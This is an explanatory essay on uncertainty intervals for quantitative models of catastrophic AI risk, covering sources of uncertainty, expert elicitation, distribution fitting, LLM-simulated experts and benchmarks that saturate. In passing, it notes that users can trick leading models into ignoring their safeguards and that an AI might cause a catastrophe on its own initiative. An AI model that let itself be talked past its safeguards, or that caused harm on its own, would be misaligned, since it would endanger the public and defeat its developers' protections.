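# Uncertainty intervals for model-based estimates of catastrophic AI risk

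## Risk models as computer simulations, and the kinds of uncertainty in them

A quantitative risk model is a calculation that turns stated inputs into an estimate of how likely, or how large, a harm is. It can be a formula of one line or a simulation of many thousands of lines of code. Either way it has the form

output = f(inputs)

An input is any quantity that needs a value before the model can run, such as the number of attackers or the chance that one step of an attack succeeds. The rule f combines the inputs, and the output is a frequency, a probability or a loss. The model returns one number if the analyst enters a single best guess for every input, and a distribution of outputs if the analyst enters a probability distribution for every input. The analyst can then report an interval from the output distribution, commonly the 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

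Engineers and scientists have developed methods for producing uncertainty intervals, called uncertainty quantification, mostly for simulations of physical systems such as weather and reactors. Models of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) have the same form as these simulations but far less data behind them, and it is not obvious how many of these methods apply to them. An analyst may not know the value of an input, whether the formula is right, or whether it leaves out the way the harm will happen. Which of these kinds of uncertainty can an AI risk model's interval account for?

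### Risk models for AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as a combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, meaning a source of risk, to a harm. Risk estimation assigns likelihoods and severities to those steps. The scenario largely determines f, because it sets which quantities are multiplied and which are added, and estimation supplies the inputs. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the organisation SaferAI, also distinguish risk models from the capability tests that AI developers publish. A high score on a hacking test is evidence about the hazard, but an analyst cannot tell from it who will use the system, against which targets, or how much damage will follow. The score is an input to a risk model, whose output has to be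 in units of harm and likelihood.

AI risk models take several forms. A product of conditional probabilities multiplies the chance of each step in an argument given all the earlier steps, for example that someone builds an AI system able to seize power, that the system tries to, and that it succeeds. An attack-chain model splits a human attacker's operation into stages and gives each a chance of success, which help from AI may raise. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where the probabilities of each variable depend on the variables that point to it, so one cause can affect several steps at once. A simulation of AI progress updates quantities such as computing power and research effort over time, and gives a date or a probability for reaching some dangerous level of capability.

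A very small attack-chain model is enough to show most of the difficulties. It estimates the rate of catastrophic events per year from AI-assisted attacks:

rate = N × a × p

| Input | Meaning | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of groups capable of an attempt | 20 | 5 to 80 |
| a | Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| p | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

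The numbers are invented and do not describe a real threat. All three inputs have lognormal distributions, meaning that the logarithm of each is normally distributed. Each input's interval therefore extends above and below the median by the same factor, which is 4 for N, 5 for a and 10 for p. With all three inputs at their medians, the rate is 20 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.01 per year, or an average of one catastrophic event per century.

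### Where the methods come from and what they assume

According to Berger and Smith (2019), in *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification*, weather prediction became the main unclassified test case for large-scale modelling on electronic computers after the Second World War. Statisticians joined in decades later. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* includes a history in which methods for choosing the input settings date back to 1979, and methods for estimating the output at untried settings to 1989. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, places the start of the field in the 1980s, in work on the design and analysis of "computer experiments". In these, the analyst varies a simulation's inputs and studies its outputs, much as a chemist varies the temperature of a reaction.

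O'Hagan uses "simulator" for both the mathematical model and the program that runs it, and writes it as y = f(x). A deterministic simulator always gives the same y for the same x. A simulator that uses random numbers also fits this description if one counts the seed of the random number generator as an input. A simulator need not involve physics, so the formula N × a × p is one in the same sense as a climate model, though it takes much less computation.

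Most later methods build on Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown inputs until its outputs fit observed data. Analysts had usually fitted the inputs ad hoc and then made predictions with the fitted values. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept the uncertainty that remains about the inputs after fitting and tried to correct for errors that persist even at the best-fitting values. They illustrated the technique on data from a radiation release at Tomsk and on a simulated nuclear accident exercise. The approach has since spread widely. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) lists climate science, aerodynamics and reactor safety among the fields that rely on computationally demanding simulators, often because physical tests would be dangerous or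 impossible.

According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (Kersting and Kohler, 2020), methods that try to correct a model's errors require a simulation that can be run at any input values and a set of measurements from the real system that pair known inputs with observed outcomes. In the easier of the paper's two cases, the analyst also knows the distribution of the inputs. One example is a suspension system built to specifications like those of an aircraft's landing gear. Engineers dropped it 100 times from varying heights and measured how far it compressed, and two rival computer models each simulated 500 drops. Another example is a beam with vibration-damping supports, for which only ten built systems were available, each with a measured outcome.

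A laptop can evaluate an AI risk model of the form N × a × p millions of times a second, but the predicted rate can't be checked directly because there is no series of AI-caused catastrophes to compare it with. Parts of the model are easier to test. Touzet and colleagues suggest comparing estimates with records of past incidents and with uplift studies, which are experiments on how much AI help improves people's performance at a task. Such comparisons can correct a step in the chain, but they do not show whether multiplying the steps together gives the right rate.

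Berger and Smith distinguish "weather-like" from "climate-like" forecasting tasks. In a weather-like task, forecasters have a huge archive of earlier forecasts and outcomes against which to check new ones. For example, on 13 October 2013 weather models indicated that a major storm might arrive on 28 October. Six days before that date, the storm appeared in many of the 51 simulations that forecasters run as a set, and three days before, it appeared in virtually all of them. Forecasters can use the archive to see how often a storm follows when most of the simulations contain one. A task is climate-like when the forecast reaches far ahead compared with the lifetime of the model, or even of the modeller, so nobody can score the model before using it. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk are climate-like, even when they concern only the next few years, because AI systems change faster than outcomes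 accumulate.

Berger and Smith disagree about how far to trust the statistical formalism. Berger generally supports it, while Smith doubts that it can supply probabilities fit for decisions about geophysical systems, and their article takes a position between the two. Smith's doubts concern models built on well-tested physics. AI risk models have no comparable theory behind their inputs, so it is hard to see how they could avoid the same doubts. *Escape from model land* also gives grounds for doubt. It proposes judging a simulation's value for decisions by its consistency with the past, its performance on data not used to build it, and expert judgement, and it holds that plausible principles are never enough on their own. A model of unprecedented catastrophes has to rely mostly on expert judgement.

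### Six sources of uncertainty

Kennedy and O'Hagan also listed six ways a simulator's prediction can go wrong, each of which has a counterpart in AI risk.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the value of a fixed constant in the model. In the example, p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is such a constant. The analyst can only say that it probably lies between 0.0001 and 0.01.

Model inadequacy, which later writers usually call discrepancy, is the gap between the real process and the model's output when every input has its correct value. The formula N × a × p treats attempts as identical and independent, but real attackers learn. In phishing, for example, Touzet and colleagues note that an attacker's first 100 failures inform the design of the 101st attempt, and they warn that a model that ignores this will understate the risk of an eventual success. At the medians, the twenty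 groups together make ten attempts a year and reach their hundredth failure after about a decade. If by then they share what they have learned and succeed ten times as often, a formula that started with the correct p will give an estimate that is too low by a factor of ten.

Residual variability is the variation that remains in the real process when all the conditions in the model are fixed. Two equally skilled groups can make the same attempt, and only one succeeds because a guard is off sick. *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue* (2022) treats this as randomness that remains even when the parameters and conditions are fully specified. In the example, it explains why most years would pass without a catastrophe and a few would not, even though the rate is the same every year.

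Parametric variability arises when the analyst deliberately leaves an input free to vary because it varies in the world. The number of capable groups could be treated this way, since arrests and splits change it from year to year. A forecast for an unspecified year has to allow for the whole distribution of values. Even if the analyst described that distribution perfectly, the output would still vary.

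Observation error is error in the data used to fit or test the model. For example, if the analyst estimates a, the number of attempts per group, from police and intelligence records, the data will miss undetected attempts and include some hoaxes. The arterial study left observation error out of its calculations because its comparison data came from another simulation and had no measurement noise. A risk model that uses no observations also has no observation error, but this does not make it more reliable.

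Code uncertainty is uncertainty about what the program would produce at settings nobody has run. It arises with slow simulators, for which Collins and colleagues mention single runs that take minutes, hours or even days. Because these simulators are slow, analysts fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation, to a limited number of runs and use it for other settings, where it may be somewhat wrong. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021) notes that this uncertainty is zero when the analyst uses the original model directly. It is therefore zero for N × a × p, which needs no emulator, but it would matter for a detailed simulation of AI progress that takes an hour per run.

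Mistakes are not a separate category of uncertainty. O'Hagan, in *Uncertainty in Computer Models*, groups bugs and solution errors with faults in the model's structure, and the nuclear survey likewise counts numerical error as part of model uncertainty. A wrong cell reference in a spreadsheet that calculates AI risk is also model uncertainty, and no distribution on N, a or p will account for it.

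### Variability and ignorance

Some of these sources describe real variation between cases or years, which is known as aleatory uncertainty. More knowledge would let an analyst describe this variation better but would not remove it. Other sources come from ignorance of something that has a definite value. This is known as epistemic uncertainty, and more evidence could reduce it. O'Hagan illustrates it with a model of groundwater flow that requires the permeability of one particular block of rock, meaning how easily water passes through it. The block is unique, and its permeability is fixed but unknown to the modeller.

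O'Hagan holds that almost all the uncertainty in the analysis of simulator outputs is of this second sort. The analyst can still use probability distributions for both sorts under the Bayesian view, on which a probability can express a degree of belief. Touzet and colleagues likewise judge the uncertainty about AI to be largely epistemic. They point to the lack of historical data and outside researchers' limited access to AI systems. They also note that developers build these systems by fitting billions of numbers to data instead of designing each component, so even the developers have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour.

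Variability and ignorance affect the calculation differently. Suppose an analyst knew for certain that the rate of catastrophic events was 0.01 per year and that events occurred independently. There would still be about a 90% chance of no events in a decade. That randomness is variability, and it would remain however much the analyst learned about N, a and p. The range of possible rates, by contrast, comes from ignorance.

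Confusing the two can make an interval too narrow or too wide. In the example, the distribution for p expresses ignorance about a single average chance of success. If the same distribution instead described actual, well-understood differences between attempts, most of them nearly hopeless and a few promising, only the average of p would matter over many attempts. That average is about 0.0027, well above the median, because the few promising attempts raise it. With N at 20 and a at 0.5, the rate would be about 0.027, and p would add nothing to the width of its interval. An expert who says "somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.01" could mean either, so whoever asks the question has to find out which.

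The boundary between chance and ignorance also depends on how detailed the model is. Whether an attempt succeeds looks like chance in a model with a single probability of success, p. If the model instead has separate inputs for each group's skill and equipment, part of that apparent chance becomes ignorance about particular groups, which an investigator could in principle reduce.

### The nuclear regulators' division

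Reactor safety analysts faced a related problem when estimating the frequency of accidents so rare that they had few to count. Their risk models are called probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts from the split between variability and ignorance. The PRA itself describes the randomness of events such as pump failures. The guidance divides ignorance about the PRA into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

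Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers in the model, such as failure rates. Model uncertainty concerns how the model represents a process, and completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out. In an early draft, the NRC distinguished omissions that nobody has recognised from those that analysts know about but have no agreed method for including. The example has an omission of the second kind, since it counts attacks by human groups but has no term for an AI system that causes a catastrophe on its own initiative.

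The nuclear scheme and the list of six line up roughly as follows.

| Entry in the list of six | Nuclear type | Variability or ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter uncertainty | Parameter | Ignorance |
| Model inadequacy | Model | Ignorance |
| Residual variability | None; the PRA describes it | Variability |
| Parametric variability | None for the variation itself; parameter, if its distribution is in doubt | Variability |
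| Observation error | None of its own; it adds to parameter uncertainty | Both: random noise and unknown bias |
| Code uncertainty | None of its own | Ignorance |
| No separate entry | Completeness | Ignorance |

The last row shows the largest difference. Kennedy and O'Hagan did not need a completeness entry because they had measurements. Real data include the effects of whatever the modeller forgot, so an omission that matters in the measured cases shows up as a gap between data and output and counts as model inadequacy. Regulators have too few severe accidents to rely on this comparison, which is probably why they need a separate heading for what is missing. AI risk modellers are in the same position or a worse one, since the nuclear guidance at least concerns a known type of machine, the light-water reactor, and well-defined outputs such as the frequency of core damage.

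### What "input uncertainty" means

The phrase "input uncertainty" regularly causes confusion because fields use it differently. O'Hagan uses it for uncertainty about a simulation's starting values, the outside influences that drive it and its internal parameters, since he counts all three as inputs. A scheme by Walker and colleagues (2003), restated in *Enhance accuracy in Software cost and schedule estimation* (2011), limits it to uncertainty about outside driving forces and the data fed to the model, such as climate records or land-use maps, and lists parameter uncertainty separately. In the nuclear survey, "parameter uncertainty" covers both ignorance of a value and random variation in it. *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?* (2022) adds that some disciplines use "model uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about the model's structure, although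 the phrase could easily describe everything on the list.

It helps to define a risk model's inputs broadly, as everything that needs a value, and to define the kinds of uncertainty about them more narrowly. Input uncertainty is uncertainty about the outside conditions fed to the model, or about the distribution from which they vary, while parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about a fixed constant inside the model. In the example, uncertainty about N and a is input uncertainty, because they describe how many groups there are and how active they are, and uncertainty about p is parameter uncertainty. An interval calculated from the three distributions includes both kinds. It does not account for attackers who learn or for catastrophes without an attacker, and it would be the same even if those were the main danger.

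## Choosing the output, listing the inputs and giving each a distribution

The distributions for N, a and p in the example are invented. In a real analysis, someone has to decide what the model estimates and which quantities it needs, then use evidence to give each quantity a distribution. The output has to be defined first because changing its definition changes the question that every expert has to answer.

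### Fixing the output

A usable output has a unit, a period and a threshold, and is defined clearly enough that two people could later agree on whether the event had happened. The example's output, catastrophic events per year, doesn't specify how much damage makes a catastrophe or which years count. The Forecasting Research Institute used a tighter definition in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

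Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts a looser question. A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody adds AI-specific safeguards. Saeri and colleagues note that these thresholds may not be equivalent, and that two experts may have had different harms in mind for the same risk. These problems matter less for ranking risks, which was their purpose, but a formula like N × a × p can produce an output in only one unit.

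*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses the field of harm to guide the choice of unit, and measures harm from cyberattacks in US dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method, with expected damage per year as the output. An expected value doesn't show how likely each level of damage is. A certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected value, though most people would call only the $100 billion loss a catastrophe. The second paper acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount.

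The inputs also have to cover the same period as the output. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) sought an annual risk but first asked respondents about a three-month window, and asked about twelve months only in a later wave. Converting a quarterly risk to an annual one depends on how the quarters are related. If they are independent, a 10% chance per quarter makes a 34% chance per year. But a group that can't write a worm in January probably can't in April either, so the yearly figure may be little more than 10%.

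### Listing the inputs and marking each one

The list should include quantities that the formula leaves implicit. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, which amounts to fixing the chance of getting past the developer's safeguards at 1. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because users could still trick even leading models into ignoring their safeguards, and they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve. Halstead and Righetti found such a quantity in their own model after using it. They had defined willingness as the probability that at least one attacker in a class would release a worm if able to. That probability rises with the number of attackers in the class, and they now think that number should have been a separate input.

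Every item on the list is then a choice, a variable quantity or a fixed unknown.

A choice is an input whose settings the analyst wants to compare, such as the release policy or the assumed level of AI ability. The analyst runs the model once for each setting and doesn't assign probabilities to the settings. Suppose that safeguards would cut the median of p from 0.001 to 0.0003. With the other inputs at their medians, the rate is 0.01 per year without safeguards and 0.003 with them. Giving each policy a 50% chance produces an average of 0.0065, which isn't the rate under either policy and doesn't help a regulator decide whether to require the safeguards. An insurer who has no say in that decision does have a reason to assign probabilities to the policies, so whether to treat an input as a choice depends on who will use the estimate.

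Halstead and Righetti assume a level of AI ability. They ask how much risk worms would pose if a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop "elite exploits" in three months of full-time work. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one spreads without any action by the user, gives a high degree of control over the machine and works on widely used software. By default, they also assume that the model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, and that it has no safeguards. Their result is the risk under those conditions, and estimating the overall risk also requires knowing how likely the conditions are. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, similarly uses scenarios of AI progress, partly to isolate the risk that rapid progress would add.

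Uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity comes entirely from ignorance, while uncertainty about a variable quantity also includes its variability. The expert's range for a variable quantity has to match the output. If the output is an average rate over ten years, the expert should give a range for the ten-year average of N. If the output is the rate in a single future year, the range also has to cover year-to-year swings, so it will be wider.

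| Item in the example | Mark | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that counts as a catastrophe | Choice | Fix it in the definition of the output |
| AI ability and safeguards | Choice | Run the model once per setting |
| N, capable groups | Variable | Distribution for the variation, plus doubt about that distribution |
| a, attempts per group | Variable | As for N |
| p, average chance of success | Fixed unknown | Distribution for ignorance |

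### What records and experiments can supply

A count of past events can be turned into a distribution almost mechanically. Halstead and Righetti count two worms (programs that spread by themselves), WannaCry and NotPetya, that encrypted or wiped data and did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025. This implies a chance of about 13% a year of such an attack. If these worms arrive at random at a constant rate, two events in 17 years also imply a range for that rate. A standard Bayesian calculation using the Jeffreys prior, a starting distribution meant to favour no particular rate, gives a median of 0.13 per year and a 90% interval of 0.03 to 0.33.

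Even that tenfold range is probably too narrow. Both worms appeared in 2017 and used exploits that had recently leaked from the US National Security Agency. Counting them as a single episode gives a median of 0.07 and an interval of 0.01 to 0.23. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which AI may well change. The record can therefore inform the baseline risk, without help from AI, but the effect of AI has to be estimated from other evidence.

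Records of damage are less reliable than counts of attacks. One dataset of major worms puts the damage from SoBig (2003) at $65 billion and from MyDoom (2004) at $67 billion. The original sources give no method, so nobody can check these figures, and Halstead and Righetti consider both substantial overestimates. They use the dataset only for the trend in the number of attacks, arguing that any exaggeration has probably been steady over time.

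Murray and colleagues estimated how many mid-sized criminal groups use a flaw in a public-facing web application to attack small and medium-sized firms, then both encrypt and steal the victim's data. No record contains this count, so they started from an assumed 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. They took about 200 of these to be of the right size and skill, 40% of those to target such firms, 40% of the remainder to use both encryption and theft, and 29% of what was left to break in through a web application flaw, which gives about 10 groups. For the low estimate of 1 and the high estimate of 40, they lowered or raised the first three proportions together.

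The study labels 1 and 40 as the 5th and 95th percentiles, but it is hard to know which percentiles they really are. If the proportions are independent and each low value is itself a 5th percentile, a total as small as 1 would occur well under 1% of the time, because the proportions would rarely all be low at once. That makes the range too wide. But the study also treats the figure of 700 as fixed, even though it rests on guessed sizes for eight ransomware operators, and that makes the range too narrow.

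Murray and colleagues regard uplift studies, experiments that could measure the effect of AI directly, as the ideal source of evidence. But these studies are expensive and cover only AI systems that already exist, and nobody can run a realistic one with a state's best hackers. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are cheaper and easier to repeat. The cyber study used Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. The study still had to link every input it estimated to one of these benchmarks, including the chance that a victim pays the ransom, and many of its experts found that link hard to judge.

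Someone also has to judge how much an AI system that can solve a given task would help real attackers, because no data link performance on the task to help in real attacks. Expert judgement is therefore currently the main source for estimating AI's effect on the inputs.

### How SaferAI obtained its inputs

The cyber study, from December 2025, covers nine scenarios. They range from phishing by a lone amateur, through data theft, ransomware and sabotage of power grids, to espionage by a leading state against an arms manufacturer. Each scenario has four factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The first three correspond to N, a and p. An attempt succeeds only if every step in it does, such as gaining access and moving through the victim's network, so its probability of success is the product of the steps'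 probabilities. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step succeeded.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, because the workload was so heavy. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 sets of estimates. Murray and colleagues reduced the work somewhat by skipping any step with a baseline chance of success of 85% or more, since AI could hardly raise it. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

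They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi method in which experts answer separately, learn how others answered and then answer again.

1. Each expert worked alone and gave four numbers for every quantity: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between those two. They also wrote down their reasons.
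2. The experts met in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and discussed where they disagreed and why.
3. Each expert gave a second and final set of answers, again alone.
4. The researchers fitted a curve to each answer and combined the experts with equal weight, sampling all of one expert's answers together.

Experts state their confidence because people disagree about what "plausible" means. According to the protocol's developers, experts make smaller errors when they choose their own bounds and then say how sure they are of them than when they are asked outright for a 90% interval. The analyst then converts every answer to the same confidence level. If an expert is 90% sure of "1 to 40", that is already a 90% interval. If the expert is only 70% sure, those numbers are the 15th and 85th percentiles, and the 90% interval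 on a lognormal curve runs from about 0.3 to 118.

In the discussion, some experts argued that AI would add few new actors. They said the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is being accepted by the operator (one group asked for a deposit of one bitcoin), and technical help does not change that. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old ransomware code. The experts differed far more on counts and amounts, such as the number of actors or the size of a ransom, than on probabilities, and the differences grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Part of the contrast between amounts and probabilities may arise only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

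Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. This suggests that at least some experts set their widths with little regard to how unusual their views were. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability on one factor. These checks don't test whether the answers are correct, so all nine experts could still be wrong.

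### From three numbers to a curve

The model cannot sample from a best guess and a range until the analyst has chosen a curve that fits them. For probabilities, the cyber study uses the beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For counts and amounts it uses the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum A to a maximum B. Its peak is at the most likely value m, and its mean is fixed at

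mean = (A + 4m + B) / 6

The expert supplies m and the plausible range, and a computer searches for the A and B that bring the curve's percentiles closest to that range.

For the number of ransomware groups, for example, the researchers' baseline figures are a most likely value of 10, a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. An expert's answer would have the same form. A count can't be negative, so A can't be below 0. With A at 0, a maximum of about 69 puts the 95th percentile at 40, but the 5th percentile is then 2.9 instead of 1. No other choice of A and B fits all three figures, because a PERT curve that starts at 0 or above and peaks at 10 never has much more than 1% of its area below 1.

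A lognormal curve, the kind used for N, a and p, can match both ends of the range exactly, but it then peaks at 1.8.

| | Stated | PERT | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Most likely value | 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Median | not stated | 16 | 6.3 |
| 95th percentile | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean | not stated | 18 | 12 |

The same three numbers thus give a mean of 18 groups or 12, depending on the curve, and expected damage would differ by the same ratio. The PERT curve also rules out more than 69 groups, while the lognormal gives that a chance of nearly 2%. Murray and colleagues count hard limits as an advantage because they exclude impossible values. In a catastrophe model, however, these limits can also exclude the cases that matter most. The study itself warns that damage per attack probably has rare, extreme values that its method captures poorly.

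Halstead and Righetti compared beta and lognormal curves for their probabilities and found that median expected damages typically differed by less than 20%. The choice may have mattered so little because they fitted their lognormal curves to percentiles and didn't have to match a most likely value. An analyst can avoid much of the trouble by asking for a median instead of a most likely value. Murray and colleagues chose the most likely value because of evidence that experts tend to report it whatever the question. If experts do this, it is better to show them the fitted curve, so that they can object that 16 groups is too many for a middle value.

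### Experts played by a language model

The cyber study also used simulated experts for all nine scenarios. The researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had it estimate each quantity in a single round. In early trials, an extra round had not noticeably improved the answers.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of counts and amounts were often lower, by up to 70%. They also agreed with one another more closely than the humans did. This could be real agreement, but all five personas ran on one model, so their answers hold less information than those of five separate people. The simulated experts were also less consistent than the humans. They sometimes expected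 less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them that it could solve all the easier ones as well.

The narrow ranges also helped lower the estimates in other scenarios. For espionage by a top state and ransomware against large firms, the model's estimate of expected damage fell when attackers used the best AI of October 2025. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other cause is that the ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Narrowing the range of a distribution with a long upper tail lowers its mean even if the median stays the same. In the example, shrinking p's range from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 3 lowers its mean from 0.0027 to about 0.00125. This cuts the expected rate by about half, even though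 no one has judged attacks less likely to succeed.

Simulated experts are therefore more useful for finding quantities that deserve a human's time than for setting the width of an interval. Their estimates could be compared with people's in only one scenario, where the two groups disagreed most on the counts and amounts, which have the widest ranges. A human expert reviewed all the simulated values, but only to catch implausible ones.

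### GovAI's survey on computer worms

Halstead and Righetti, who work at the research organisation GovAI, made different choices at almost every step.

| | Murray and colleagues | Halstead and Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 9 cybersecurity experts | 13 superforecasters; 8 experts in the first wave, 4 in the second |
| Discussion between answers | Yes | No |
| AI ability | Five levels on each benchmark | One hypothetical study result |
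| Damage | Estimated by the experts | Set by the authors at $1–150 billion |
| Direct question about the total risk | No | Yes |

The direct question is a valuable addition because respondents who think the model has the wrong structure can give a different total, but cannot express that disagreement by filling in the model's inputs. Here the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI had the assumed ability, 3.5 times the experts' baseline. The median superforecaster said 15%, three times the superforecasters' baseline.

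Respondents' answers to another direct question were inconsistent with their other estimates. When asked for the expected damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026 without further AI progress, the median expert answered about $15 billion and the median superforecaster $10 billion. History suggests roughly $1 billion a year. Their answers about the chance of a $10 billion worm imply expected damage of $2.4 billion and $1 billion, respectively, from the first such attack. Smaller or later worms could make up some of the difference, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to account for most of the damage, and they call the higher figures implausible. Respondents produced those figures by assigning probabilities to bands of damage that went up to $10 trillion. At that scale, a tenth of a percentage point adds several billion dollars to the expected value, and few people can judge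 probabilities that precisely.

### Intervals that are too narrow

People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In one experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students to give ranges for various quantities, each wide enough that only 2% should miss the truth. About 40% missed.

Specialists do better in their own fields, but often still not well enough. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a test in which experts answer the questions of interest and also give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. With 20 such test questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% intervals should contain about 18 of the answers. Cooke's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used this method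 and found that most of the roughly 320 experts scored below 5%, the usual cut-off for rejecting a hypothesis.

Cooke's remedy is performance weighting. Each expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Experts below a set level of accuracy get no weight. A narrow range therefore raises an expert's weight only if their ranges also tend to contain the truth. Neither AI survey tested its respondents on questions of this kind, and both weighted everyone equally. Suitable test questions, such as next quarter's count of ransomware victims, would not be hard to find. But skill at predicting such counts may not carry over to judging how much a future AI system will help attackers. With nine experts, the weighting could also leave only one or two with any influence.

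Training takes fewer resources but only partly solves the problem. After feedback on their first answers, Alpert and Raiffa's students missed about half as often, which was still roughly ten times the intended rate.

The analyst can also widen the ranges afterwards. Suppose test questions show that an expert's 90% intervals contain the true answer only half the time. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the analyst has to make the expert's range 2.4 times as wide on that scale. For p, a factor of 10 either side of the median becomes a factor of about 275, and the interval runs from 0.000004 to 0.27. A lognormal distribution is unsuitable at this width because it gives p a 2% chance of exceeding 1, and those impossible values dominate the mean. The analyst then has to switch to a distribution that stays below 1, such as the beta.

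### Benchmarks that run out

An input that depends on a benchmark score goes out of date as AI improves. For its "state of the art" setting, the cyber study used the best scores of October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. About seventeen months earlier, GPT-4o had scored 12.5% on Cybench.

The translation from scores to inputs was rough even then. The experts had judged each AI system by the hardest task it could solve, assuming it could also solve every easier one. The best system on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. The researchers added up these ranks and concluded that the system was equivalent to one that solves the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those.

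Since then, AI has improved most in the skill these benchmarks were meant to measure. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, did so 181 times. The study's "state of the art" inputs therefore describe AI well behind the best systems of December 2026, and quoting them as current would be misleading.

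Entering new scores into the same mapping stops helping once an AI system solves the hardest task selected from each benchmark, which is the mapping's top level. A more capable system gets the same inputs, so at that level the mapping gives at best a lower limit on the help attackers receive. The human experts' estimates of the number of actors and the size of the damage also differed most at the top level, so the intervals should widen as AI approaches it. For now, an analyst can extend the upper ends of the ranges beyond the top-level values, but will eventually need harder tasks and a new round of expert estimates, which takes weeks or months.

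Halstead and Righetti's condition avoids this problem because it concerns what people can do with AI, not a test score. But checking it requires an experiment with real hackers. Without one, they can say only that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, might meet it. The median respondents in their survey had expected AI to reach that point around 2030, which Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

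### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Some of the best evidence about AI risk is private. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little about their operations and victims sometimes don't disclose attacks, to protect their reputations. Halstead and Righetti found it hard to judge how well today's defences would stop a future worm, because this depends on offensive techniques that are difficult to learn about without classified information.

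AI developers hold private evidence too. Suppose an outside evaluator sees a developer's internal data and reports that the developer's AI systems are improving twice as fast as before, but the developer keeps most of the supporting evidence secret. A simulation of AI progress could use the evaluator's figure directly as an input.

An analyst who does so is relying on the evaluator's judgement, much as with an expert who gives a number but withholds the reasons. The analyst can't tell how much of the doubling rests on measurement, or whether the same evidence has already influenced another expert on the panel. A sensible approach is to give such an input a wider range than the evaluator might, and to run the model again using only public evidence for that input. The difference between the two results shows how much of the estimate readers have to take on trust.

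## Dependence between inputs

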